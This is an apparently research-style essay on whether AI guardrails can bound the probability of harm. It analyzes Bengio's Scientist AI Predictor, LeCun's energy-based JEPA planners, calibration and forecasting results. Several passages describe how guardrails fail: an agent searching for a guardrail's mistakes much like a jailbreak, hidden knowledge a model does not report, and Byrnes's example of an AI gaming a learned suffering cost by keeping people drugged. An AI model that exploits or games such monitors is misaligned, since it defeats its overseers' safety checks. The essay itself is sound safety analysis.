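Even a perfect approximation is wrong if its target is wrong. Bengio and colleagues require at least one model in the class to be correct, and defend this by allowing programs of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. A correct model is therefore probably in the class, but it can still have very little weight.

Its weight depends on the language used to describe theories. If the language has a term for "cracks above a certain force", the two theories about the cups might be equally long, which gives a risk of 45%. If another language needs seven more bits for the second theory, the risk is 0.8%. The owner's decision would then depend on which language someone chose. The 2025 proposal calls the choice of language an important question and says it remains open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories.

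The usual defence of the prior is that data eventually outweigh it. Each cup that survives a 30-newton grip divides the odds of the second theory by about ten, and each one that breaks multiplies them by 900, so seven bits in the prior matter little after a few tests. But such data may not exist for a catastrophe that has never happened and that nobody can safely test. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

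### Knowledge that never reaches the output

A network may also contain information that its answers don't reflect. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report that information rather than what a person would say.

The Predictor's distinction between facts and claims helps because a user can ask whether x is true instead of asking what people say about x. The training objective also penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues admit that this solves only part of the problem, since internal representations that no sentence expresses could still hold information. They add that such hidden knowledge doesn't violate epistemic caution. Even a predictor that answers 50% to every question satisfies that definition, though J would penalize it.

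The summary of Bengio's talk states the position more simply, saying that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety. That is reasonable if ignorance leads to a high estimate of risk, since an answer of 50% would stop almost any dangerous action. It is less reassuring in the fourth row of the table, where the Predictor's answer is 6% but the posterior is 60%. A guardrail that blocks any action with an estimated risk above 10% would allow that one, while a guardrail that requires a confident answer, below 5%, would block it. So the guarantee depends on both the Predictor and how the guardrail uses its answer.

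### Proofs, assumptions and what exists

Bengio and colleagues reserve the words "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow from their stated definitions and requirements, and use "claim" and "assumption" for informal parts. The main steps towards an accurate predictor have the following status:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| If futures with equal prior probability swap places, the exact posterior stays the same | Proved |
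| Confident departures from the posterior become rare | Proved, if Q converges to the posterior |
| Q converges to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| The model class contains a correct model | Required |
| The only minimum of J is the posterior | Required |
| Facts usually explain the data better than claims alone | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| The Predictor interprets statements as intended | Assumed, with an informal argument |
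| The trained Predictor is accurate | Claimed, given enough data and computation |

A separate theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, under further conditions.

In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero introduced the paper on 2 July as a new mathematical framework. The paper gives requirements for the program that rewrites sources but no completed algorithm, so both changes that Bengio described to 80,000 Hours still need a full specification. Small precedents include a 2022 study in which Tristan Deleu, Bengio and others trained networks to sample causal models in approximate proportion to their posterior probability. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried such methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

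LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the team first wants to build a guardrail for existing models, with a completely new model "maybe at the end". The plan in the 2025 proposal was to make such a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, but the 2026 design does not start from a pretrained language model. A successful guardrail of that kind would therefore test only part of the argument for the Predictor.

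## Is normalization easy when the questions are yes or no?

Bengio's Predictor gives a probability for one statement at a time. A statement can only be true or false, so its partition function has just two terms. If the energies of "true" and "false" are F₁ and F₀, the Gibbs formula gives

P(true) = exp(−βF₁) / (exp(−βF₁) + exp(−βF₀)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(F₀ − F₁)))

The last expression is the sigmoid function, which also gives the probability that a unit in a Boltzmann machine switches on. A network only has to output the difference β(F₀ − F₁), known as the logit. A logit of 0 means a 50% probability of "true", 2.2 means 90% and −4.6 means 1%. The probability of "false" is the remainder, so normalization is exact and takes almost no computation. By contrast, Z for a video includes a term for every possible video.

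LeCun's argument that Z is intractable therefore doesn't apply directly to Bengio's outputs. Each output is also the probability of an event, which is what a bound on harm requires. "The car will hit a cyclist in the next ten seconds" covers every video in which that happens, so we don't have to add up the probabilities of the individual videos. But the network has to learn that total instead, and the sigmoid doesn't help with that, because it normalizes the answers of even an untrained network.

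Bengio and colleagues keep the Predictor's outputs strictly between 0 and 1 and store them with a fixed number of binary digits. With 16 digits, the smallest risk it can output is 1 in 65,536. To enforce a limit of one in a million, an owner needs at least 20 digits.

### When answers contradict each other

Normalization becomes difficult again when there are several statements. N statements have 2^N joint truth assignments, so ten statements have 1,024. Coherent answers have to come from a single distribution over these assignments, but a network that answers each question separately only ensures that the probabilities of "true" and "false" sum to one for each question.

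Suppose a predictor gives a 70% chance that the road ahead is icy, a 60% chance that the car in front will brake, and a 20% chance of both. Each answer is normalized, but together they leave a negative probability for the case in which neither happens:

| | Car brakes | Car doesn't brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Not icy | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

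The probability of both events must be between P(A) + P(B) − 1, which is 30% here, and the smaller of the two events' probabilities, which is 60%. If a collision requires both ice and braking, a guardrail with a 25% limit would let the car drive on, even though the predictor's other two answers imply a risk of at least 30%.

A designer can rule out such contradictions by putting the statements in a fixed order and predicting each one given those before it, as an autoregressive model does with words. N sigmoids then define one normalized distribution over all 2^N assignments. However, finding the probability of the last statement on its own requires summing over 2^(N−1) combinations of the others. Bengio's Predictor outputs any such probability directly, but Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice it will never represent an exactly consistent distribution.

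Inconsistency is at least easy to measure, because the outcome doesn't have to be known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) treats a forecaster's answers as betting odds and calculates how much profit a gambler could guarantee. In the example above, the gambler sells a $1 bet on ice for $0.70 and one on braking for $0.60, and buys a $1 bet on both for $0.20. The gambler takes in $1.10 overall and never owes more than $1 once the bets are settled, so the guaranteed profit is $0.10.

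Their actual measure uses logarithmic odds, which makes it more sensitive near 0 and 1. Giving 50% to a statement and 60% to its negation scores 0.01, their threshold for failure. Giving 89% and 1% is also ten points off a total of 100%, but it scores 0.057.

Among the 2024 language models tested on questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on a statement and its negation, 56% of the checks on two wordings of the same question, and 24% of the checks on "A and B". Models have improved a great deal since then. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, although he works with a company that makes them. The checks on conditional probabilities require more than probabilities that add up to 100%.

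Making a forecaster consistent doesn't make it accurate. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to related questions until they agreed better. This improved results on the type of check they had adjusted for, but didn't reliably improve results on other checks or the forecasts themselves. Still, the more consistent models tended to be better forecasters. On the website questions, the correlation between errors in conditional probabilities and the Brier score was 0.92, partly because stronger models do better at both.

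### Averaging over unobserved facts

Most questions depend on facts that nobody has stated. If h stands for one combination of truth values for those facts, then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, h) · P(h|x) over all combinations h

This sum, known as marginalization, has 2^m terms for m unobserved statements. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, models that specify how each variable depends on a few others. A method that was efficient in every case would also efficiently solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists think have no efficient general solution.

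Suppose a logic puzzle has 50 yes-or-no unknowns, each set by its own fair coin toss, and y is the statement that all the puzzle's conditions hold. P(y) is then the number of solutions divided by 2⁵⁰, so telling whether P(y) is zero is as hard as telling whether the puzzle has a solution.

Ten thousand random draws are enough to approximate P(y) to within about one percentage point. But if we ask whether the first unknown is true given that all the conditions hold, random draws provide no information until one happens to solve the puzzle. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating such conditional probabilities is NP-hard, and a Bayesian posterior is always conditional on data. These results concern the worst case. Many real problems have structure that makes the sum manageable, as the check reader's graph did, but there is no guarantee that questions about harm do.

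Bengio and colleagues use the Explainer to approximate the sum. For a given question, it proposes a few latent statements that might matter, sometimes with an order for considering them. The Predictor gives a probability for each, and the program uses these probabilities to draw truth values at random. The Predictor then answers the original question as if those values were known. The program repeats this and averages the answers, a technique called Monte Carlo averaging.

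Suppose the question is whether a robot will break a cup. The Explainer proposes two statements, "the cup has a hairline crack" and "the force sensor reads too low". The Predictor gives the first a probability of 10%, and it gives the second 20% whether or not the cup is cracked.

| Crack | Faulty sensor | Probability | Risk of breakage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
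| Yes | No | 8% | 50% | 4.0% |
| No | Yes | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |
| No | No | 72% | 1% | 0.7% |

The total is 10.1%. The program could add up all four combinations here, but with many latent statements it has to sample. An estimate from 100 random draws would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and 10,000 draws would reduce that to 0.18.

If the Predictor were coherent, none of this would change its answer, because the direct answer would already be 10.1%. The method can help only because networks are not coherent and may be more accurate on small steps than on the whole question. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify more confidence than a direct guess. One of the checks by Paleka and colleagues compares a direct answer with an average over one other statement, and o1-mini failed it 47% of the time on the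 website questions. So the two answers often disagree, but we can't tell from the check which is closer to the truth.

Random draws can still miss rare explanations, just as sampled videos can miss a rare accident. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Scientist AI can also produce a confidence interval around each probability, so that it can reject a question when its answer is unreliable. The spread of the Monte Carlo draws would not be enough to show that an answer is unreliable, because it reflects only the explanations sampled.

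### From statements back to words

Ordinary language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor of true-or-false statements can in principle do this equally well. If a text begins "The cup fell and", each possible next token has a corresponding statement that the text continues with that token. The statement for "broke" is true if the full text is "The cup fell and broke", "The cup fell and broke in two", or any other text that continues with "broke". Exactly one of these statements is true, so their posterior probabilities sum to one and give the same next-token distribution as a softmax.

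The Predictor's answers need not sum to one. If it gave three tokens 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and those were the whole vocabulary, each would have to be divided by their sum, 1.2. That sum is the partition function over the vocabulary again, which is feasible to compute but takes one question per token. In 2005, Frederic Morin and Bengio found a quicker way by arranging the vocabulary as a tree of yes-or-no choices. Each word's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it, so the total is automatically one, and 17 choices are enough to pick out one word from 131,072. The 2026 paper does not test whether its construction works in a trained system.

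### Are language models calibrated?

Training to predict text uses the logarithmic score, which rewards calibrated token probabilities. Later training can worsen calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers across groups of answers with similar confidence.

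The confidence a model states in its output differs from its token probabilities, and it can be poor from the start. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter model to give an answer and a numerical confidence. They trained it on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets.

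| Training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond text prediction | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In the middle row, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers in both cases, as it would if the model always gave a confidence of about 100%. The error was therefore smaller on familiar questions because the model answered them more accurately, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

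The improved reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the chosen answer has a probability p of being right, stating a confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's probability of being right as its confidence.

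The logarithmic score would not work here. An honest answer with p = 0.5 would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a nonsense answer with a confidence of 0% would score 0. The model would therefore score higher with nonsense whenever its best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted bounded rule, such as the Brier score, avoids this. The problem arises because the model chooses the answer on which it is scored, much as a JEPA helps to choose its own target. The logarithmic score is safe for a predictor that has to assess statements chosen by someone else, because that predictor can't substitute nonsense.

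The new reward reduced the calibration error to 0.03 on familiar questions, but the error was still 0.21 on new kinds of questions. Calibration therefore carried over only partly, at least in this small model.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Forecasting tournaments test larger systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 the average was −1.25.

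By summer the difference was −0.26, small enough that luck could easily explain it (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the spring, Metaculus had found the bots 2.51 points behind on 63 yes-or-no questions and 3.47 points ahead on numerical ones, though both samples were small.

ForecastBench, a separate comparison, had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

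These scores also reward telling likely events from unlikely ones, so they don't measure calibration alone. But the tournament's logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes confident errors, so a badly overconfident team would have struggled to match the professionals. Current AI can produce well-normalized, useful probabilities for yes-or-no questions, even without Bengio's new training objective.

### Rare and novel harms

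Tournaments provide much less evidence about rare events, because they have too few questions. If a bot gave 0.01% to each of 63 events and none happened, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true frequency of up to 4.6%. Showing that such events happen no more than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 questions with no occurrences.

Training with the Brier score also does little to correct errors in small probabilities. Predicting 0.01% when the true chance is 1% raises the expected penalty by 0.0001, whereas predicting 60% when the true chance is 50% raises it by 0.01, a hundred times as much. Under the logarithmic score the increases are 0.036 and 0.020, so the error about the rare event is penalized more. But the large penalty for underestimating a rare event applies only when the event happens, and the training data may contain no examples of it.

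Someone had to think of each question and define how to settle it, so the questions are not a random sample of dangers. In spring 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus bot tournament resolved to "no", and Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That advice is sound on average, but it would make a bot underestimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Good Judgment, which sells human superforecasts, says in *Not So Fast* that the tournament questions are all short-term.

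Average calibration can also hide errors on the subjects that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasts, in which collective predictions generally matched observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI progress may be one such area for both machines and people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, during the year, and AI did solve one. A single surprise like this is weak evidence of bias, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, but he describes years of underestimates.

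A guardrail needs answers to conditional questions, such as how likely harm is if a robot takes a certain action. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a good conditional forecast may not isolate the effect of the action. For the robot that always grips heavy cups harder, a forecast conditioned on a hard grip also reflects the weight of the cup.

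Finally, an AI agent that proposes actions to a guardrail can search for the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio made this point to 80,000 Hours, comparing such proposals to the "jailbreak" prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training. Suppose a predictor correctly gives a 5% risk to 999 out of 1,000 actions, but gives the last one 0.1% when its true risk is 50%. Its calibration error, averaged over all the actions, is only 0.0005. But a guardrail that blocks actions with a predicted risk above 1% would allow only the most dangerous one.

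## Can a limit on the probability of harm be set with energies alone?

Bengio's Predictor outputs a probability of harm, which a guardrail can compare directly with a limit. With an energy function, that probability must first be calculated from the energies. The calculation is short, but it depends on properties of the energies that don't affect which outcome ranks best.

### Harm as a share of the partition function

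Let x include the proposed action, and let H be the set of outcomes that count as harmful. Adding up the Gibbs probabilities of all the outcomes in H gives

P(harm|x) = Z_H(x) / Z(x), where Z_H(x) = Σ exp(−βF(x, y)) over the harmful outcomes y

Z_H is the partition function restricted to harm, so the risk is the harmful share of the total weight.

Suppose a robot's action has two safe futures, with energies 0 and 1, and one harmful future with energy 7. Its owner tolerates a 0.1% risk of harm. At β = 1, the weights are 1, 0.368 and 0.0009, and the probability of harm is about 0.07%. At β = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.607 and 0.030, and the probability is 1.8%. The owner should allow the action in the first case and forbid it in the second, although the energies are the same. The decision changes at a β of about 0.94, so even a small error in the scale β can reverse it.

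Now suppose there are 2,000 distinct harmful futures, each with energy 7, because the robot is in a crowded kitchen and can knock things over in many ways. At β = 1, together they add 1.82 to the partition function, which makes the probability of harm about 57%. Each harmful future has a probability of only 0.03%, lower than that of either safe future, so the lowest-energy prediction is still safe.

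Physicists describe a set of outcomes by its free energy, which for the harmful set is −ln(Z_H)/β. With n outcomes of equal energy E, this is E − ln(n)/β, or 7 − 7.6 = −0.6 in the kitchen example. The two safe futures together have a higher free energy, −0.31, so they are less probable than the harmful set. Dawid and LeCun give the same formula for summing over a latent variable, and note that designers usually replace the sum with a minimum because it takes less computation. Applied to the harmful futures, that shortcut would give them an energy of 7 and reduce the estimated risk from 57% to less than 0.1%.

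### What the ranking leaves open

Each change to F in the table below leaves the three futures in the original order. The probabilities are for β = 1.

| Change to F | New energies | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 7 | 0.07% |
| Add 10 | 10, 11, 17 | 0.07% |
| Halve | 0, 0.5, 3.5 | 1.8% |
| Replace F with ln(1 + F) | 0, 0.69, 2.08 | 7.7% |
| Square | 0, 1, 49 | Less than 10⁻²¹ |

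Halving the energies has the same effect as halving β. The last two rows also change the spacing between energies, so no choice of β can undo them. Any increasing transformation of F preserves the best choice, but it can move the risk anywhere between zero and one third. The upper limit is one third because the harmful future ranks last of three and must have less weight than either of the others. In the kitchen, the ranking implies only that the risk is below 2,000/2,002, or 99.9%.

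Adding a constant changes neither the ranking nor the risk, and the constant can differ from one context to the next. Call it c(x). The hinge loss depends only on differences in energy within a context, and the logarithmic score is also unaffected by c(x), so neither kind of training determines it. This defeats the simplest safety rule, a fixed energy threshold. Suppose an engineer blocks an action whenever a harmful future has an energy below 5:

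| Context | Safe energies | Harmful energy | Verdict | Probability of harm, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0, 1 | 7 | Allow | 0.07% |
| Night | −3, −2 | 4 | Block | 0.07% |
| Fog | 10, 11 | 12 | Allow | 9% |

At night, the rule blocks an action that is no riskier than the one it allows in daylight, and in fog it allows the dangerous action. LeCun, Bengio and their co-authors avoided the same mistake in 1998 by not comparing the unnormalized penalties of two different bank checks.

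Subtracting the lowest energy in each context removes c(x) and leaves gaps of 7, 7 and 2. A threshold of 5 then classifies all three cases correctly, but it would also allow the action in the kitchen, where the gap is 7 and the risk is 57%.

### Sampling without Z

A program can estimate the probability of harm without computing the normalizing constant Z. It draws samples from the Gibbs distribution, which requires only differences in energy, and counts how many are harmful. The Metropolis algorithm, introduced in 1953, starts from one possible future and proposes a random change to it. It always accepts a change that lowers the energy, and it accepts a change that raises the energy by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ), which is 0.25% for a step from energy 1 to energy 7 at β = 1. With suitable proposals and enough steps, it visits each future in proportion to its Gibbs probability, so the share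 of harmful futures among its samples approaches the probability of harm.

LeCun's argument that Z is intractable therefore doesn't rule out a limit on the probability of harm. Dawid and LeCun recommend using Monte Carlo samples to estimate an energy model's training gradient without computing the distribution explicitly.

Counting rare events takes many samples. In the example with one harmful future, telling a risk of 0.067% from a limit of 0.1% takes about 24,000 independent samples at the 95% level. About 900 are enough if the program samples at β = 0.5, where harm is 28 times as common, and multiplies each sample's weight by exp(−0.5F) to recover the answer for β = 1.

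A sampler that never reaches the harmful region is a worse problem. Suppose every series of small changes from the safe futures to the 2,000 harmful ones passes through a future with energy 20. From energy 0, the sampler would accept a step to such a future about once in 500 million attempts. Its estimate of the risk would probably be zero, when the correct figure is 57%. Engineers can start other samplers from known kinds of accident, but they still have to connect the regions to find their relative weights. Starting from known accidents also doesn't help with those nobody has thought of.

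A perfect sampler reproduces only the distribution that the energies define. If the energies were halved, it would converge on 1.8% as reliably as it converged on 0.07%. A limit on the probability of harm therefore requires both a sampler that reaches the harmful region and energies whose differences, multiplied by a known β, are log-odds. Some training methods aim to produce such energies without computing Z, but regularized JEPA training does not.

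### Why a JEPA's energies are not log-odds

Regularized JEPA training shrinks the distance between predicted and actual representations while keeping the representations of the whole dataset spread out. Neither part of the loss compares how often two outcomes follow from the same situation. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* notes that the standard loss has no separate term for the density of the representations. SIGReg's bell curve doesn't supply the relative frequencies of outcomes either, because *LeJEPA* justifies it as the best distribution for training other predictors on the representation, whatever their task, not as a forecast.

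In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes the energy as a "contrast function" that separates regions with data from regions without. Such a function can distinguish possible futures from impossible ones without distinguishing common futures from rare ones.

Suppose a robot carries a hot pan past someone, and one pass in 1,000 causes a burn. A JEPA without a latent variable will predict something very close to the safe outcome, so the energy of a burn is roughly the squared distance between the representations of the two outcomes. If the encoder places them 2 units apart, the Gibbs formula with β = 1 gives a burn a probability of 1.8%. If it places them 3 units apart, the probability is 0.01%. The correct probability is 0.1% in both cases. The anti-collapse penalties constrain the overall distribution of representations, but generally don't fix this distance. If the model has a latent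 variable that can represent either outcome, both energies are zero and the formula gives 50%.

These distances can be unreliable even for ranking plans. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) examines LeWorldModel, a JEPA that ranks plans by the distance between the predicted final representation and the goal's. Encoders keep content irrelevant to planning, which affects the distance. Scoring plans differently raised the success rate in simulated navigation by up to 54.7 percentage points. If a distance can be a poor measure of progress towards a goal, there is little reason to treat it as the log-odds of an accident.

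Designers can add the missing distribution. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) predicts an explicit distribution with several peaks over future representations. Its training also compares the distribution predicted directly for a later time with the one obtained by applying the one-step model repeatedly. If engineers can identify the harmful region of the representation space, they can estimate its total probability without choosing β. But adding a distribution makes the model probabilistic. LeCun still advises researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favour of energy-based ones in *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, and his proposal for safety relies on cost functions instead.

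### Safety limits as costs

Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". His alternative is a planner that predicts the consequences of each plan and adds up their costs. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, another set of slides, combines a task cost with guardrail costs, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". If sₜ is the predicted state after t steps and the plan has T steps, the planner looks for actions that minimize

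C_task(s_T) + Σ G(sₜ) over all steps t

The guardrail cost G applies to the whole predicted trajectory, so a plan that takes a robot through a dangerous state has a higher G even if it ends in a safe one. For example, G might be zero as long as the robot's hand stays at least half a metre from the nearest person, and large otherwise.

A large enough reduction in task cost can outweigh a finite guardrail cost. If a violation adds 100 to the guardrail cost and lowers the task cost by 150, the planner will choose the violation. To enforce a hard constraint, the program has to discard every plan that breaks the limit, however much the plan would lower the task cost. LeCun's 2026 slides describe searching for actions "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests that he means hard constraints.

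Hard constraints work well for quantities that engineers can read from the predicted states, such as force, speed or distance. Limits in newtons or metres require neither β nor Z, and an engineer can see which limit ruled out a plan. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that an agent that plans explicitly with a purely predictive model would be much easier to interpret, but notes that LeCun leaves the safety terms unspecified.

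The planner can enforce these limits only on the futures it predicts. When several futures are possible, LeCun's planner can average the costs over sampled latent variables, and his 2024 slides add the option of sweeping through a set of values and planning for the worst case. In the crowded kitchen, a planner that checks only the lowest-energy future would allow the action, despite the 57% risk. A planner that checks every future would block the action, but it would also block it if the risk were one in a billion. A car that followed this rule could never drive, because any trip could end in a crash. Someone has to decide which futures are too unlikely to check, and that decision requires at least a rough estimate of probability.

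Hard constraints also don't let a planner weigh a small chance of disaster against a benefit. In the earlier example of the car behind a truck, overtaking was worthwhile if the chance of a collision was 0.01% but not if it was 1%. A constraint against any predicted collision treats both cases the same. Planning for the average case could distinguish them, and Dawid and LeCun consider it "even better" to minimize the expected cost than the cost itself, but an expected cost is an average weighted by probabilities.

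The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) compares several kinds of limit and concludes that none is best in every respect:

| Limit | What the planner checks | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average cost over all futures | Probabilities and a correct cost for each harm |
| Chance constraint | The probability of a violation | Credible probabilities |
| Tail risk | The average cost of, say, the worst 1% of futures | Good estimates of rare outcomes |
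| Robust constraint | Every future in a chosen set | A justified choice of set |

A limit on expected cost can allow a small chance of disaster, because a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 1,000 units has the same expected cost as a scratch that is certain to happen and counts as a loss of 0.1 units. The robust constraint is the only one of the four that a planner can apply without probabilities once someone has chosen the set. The survey also recommends that researchers report what their system does when no plan meets the constraint, which matters for a car at motorway speed because it can't simply do nothing.

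Risks also accumulate over many actions. LeCun makes this point against language models in his 2024 slides: if each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This holds if errors are independent and the model can't recover from them. By the same arithmetic, if a guardrail allows a 0.1% risk of harm per action and the risks are independent, 1,000 actions at that limit have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. An owner can divide an acceptable total risk among the actions only if the risks are expressed as probabilities.

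Many harms are also harder to define than a force above 20 newtons. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, considers how to build a cost for human suffering. People could rate video frames by whether anyone nearby is in pain or enjoying themselves, and a network trained on the ratings could become a fixed part of the cost. The network would have to score situations unlike any that people had rated, while the planner searched for situations that scored well. In Byrnes's example, an AI keeps people strapped to beds on heroin, where they continually praise it and appear to be free of pain. Making the cost immutable prevents the AI from tampering with it, but also preserves any mistakes in it.

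This objection is strong against learned safety costs but much weaker against a limit on force. It also applies to learned probabilities of harm, and Bengio lists it as an open problem in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

### Calibrating energies on past outcomes

Engineers can compare an uncalibrated energy function with past outcomes. Temperature scaling, a common method, keeps the energies and chooses the β that gives the recorded outcomes the best logarithmic score. Suppose the robot has a record of 1,000 outcomes, of which 731 had energy 0 and 269 had energy 1. The best fit is β = 1, but the usual 95% margin of error allows any β from 0.86 to 1.14. The risk from the future with energy 7 could then be anywhere from 0.17% down to 0.03%, a range that includes the owner's 0.1% limit.

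More data of this kind would narrow the range for β, but it wouldn't test the energy of the harmful future. If that energy should have been 5 instead of 7, the risk at β = 1 would be 0.5%, and the two safe futures would still occur in the same ratio.

Other methods fit a curve from a score to the observed frequency of harm, which requires records of harm as well as of safe outcomes. The score could be the gap between the lowest harmful energy and the lowest energy overall. Suppose engineers have records of 10,000 actions:

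| Energy gap | Actions | Cases of harm | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| 2 to 5 | 2,500 | 25 | 1% |
| Above 5 | 7,000 | 0 | 0% |

With no harm in 7,000 independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the average risk is about 0.04%, so the owner can allow similar actions with a gap above 5. This works even if the energies aren't log-odds, because the engineers estimate the risk from the records instead of calculating it with the Gibbs formula. If someone replaced every gap with its square, the engineers could move the boundaries to 4 and 25 and get the same groups.

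But the result is an average over all the actions in the group. If 100 of the 7,000 actions took place in fog and had a 2% risk, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no harm among them. Adding more records to the group may not help, because the same gap of 6 can correspond to different risks in fog and daylight. The engineers would need separate records for each condition, or a score that takes visibility into account. They also can't recover a distinction that the encoder has dropped, such as whether a cup is cracked.

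The records can also become irrelevant. Retraining the encoder may change what a gap of 6 means. A planner that searches for the largest gap will tend to pick actions for which the model is wrong, so the frequency of harm among randomly chosen actions may greatly underestimate the frequency among the actions it picks. For harms that have never happened, there are no positive cases to fit.

For some physical harms, engineers can instead calibrate errors in predicted motion, which they can measure from ordinary safe movements without recording collisions. A JEPA's predictions don't directly establish whether a robot will respect physical constraints, so *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) adds two models and leaves the JEPA unchanged. One predicts relative motion from the JEPA's imagined futures, and the other identifies unsafe regions from the current image. The system surrounds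 the predicted motion with a margin for these errors and rejects plans that could violate the constraints.

Kim and colleagues observed no violations in simulations or trials where the robot acted on its plans, and success rates in three evaluations were 84.4%, 82.3% and 99.0%. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) also combines a JEPA with planning that allows for prediction errors. Both use conformal methods, which set margins from held-out examples. The guarantee in *JEPA-Shield* assumes that the robot starts with a safe backup plan and that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It covers plans that the robot carries out without replanning, and applies only at the boundaries between blocks of actions.

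## How do Bayesian bounds on harm work, and what do they assume?

Theories that fit the same data can disagree about the probability of a harm that has never happened. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out how much weight a guardrail should give to the theories that predict a higher probability of harm.

The bounds assume a set of theories, each of which gives probabilities for observations and a probability of harm for any proposed action. The set may be infinite, as long as the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One of them must be true and have a prior weight above zero. The "oracle" knows every theory's posterior weight exactly.

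Several theories may fit the data equally well, with one of them right. If the guardrail averages their estimates of the risk, the wrong theories can pull the average below the true risk. If it uses the highest estimate, it never underestimates the risk, but a large enough set of theories will always include one that predicts disaster. The theorems determine which theories the guardrail can ignore.

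### Independent data

Suppose that 10% of cups crack when dropped, as the true theory predicts, while a rival theory predicts 20%. Each crack halves the odds of the true theory against its rival, and each intact cup multiplies them by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Intact cups are so much more common that the natural logarithm of the odds rises by 0.037 per drop on average. If the two theories start equally probable, the true theory is typically about 39 times as probable as its rival after 100 drops and about 1,500 times as probable after 200.

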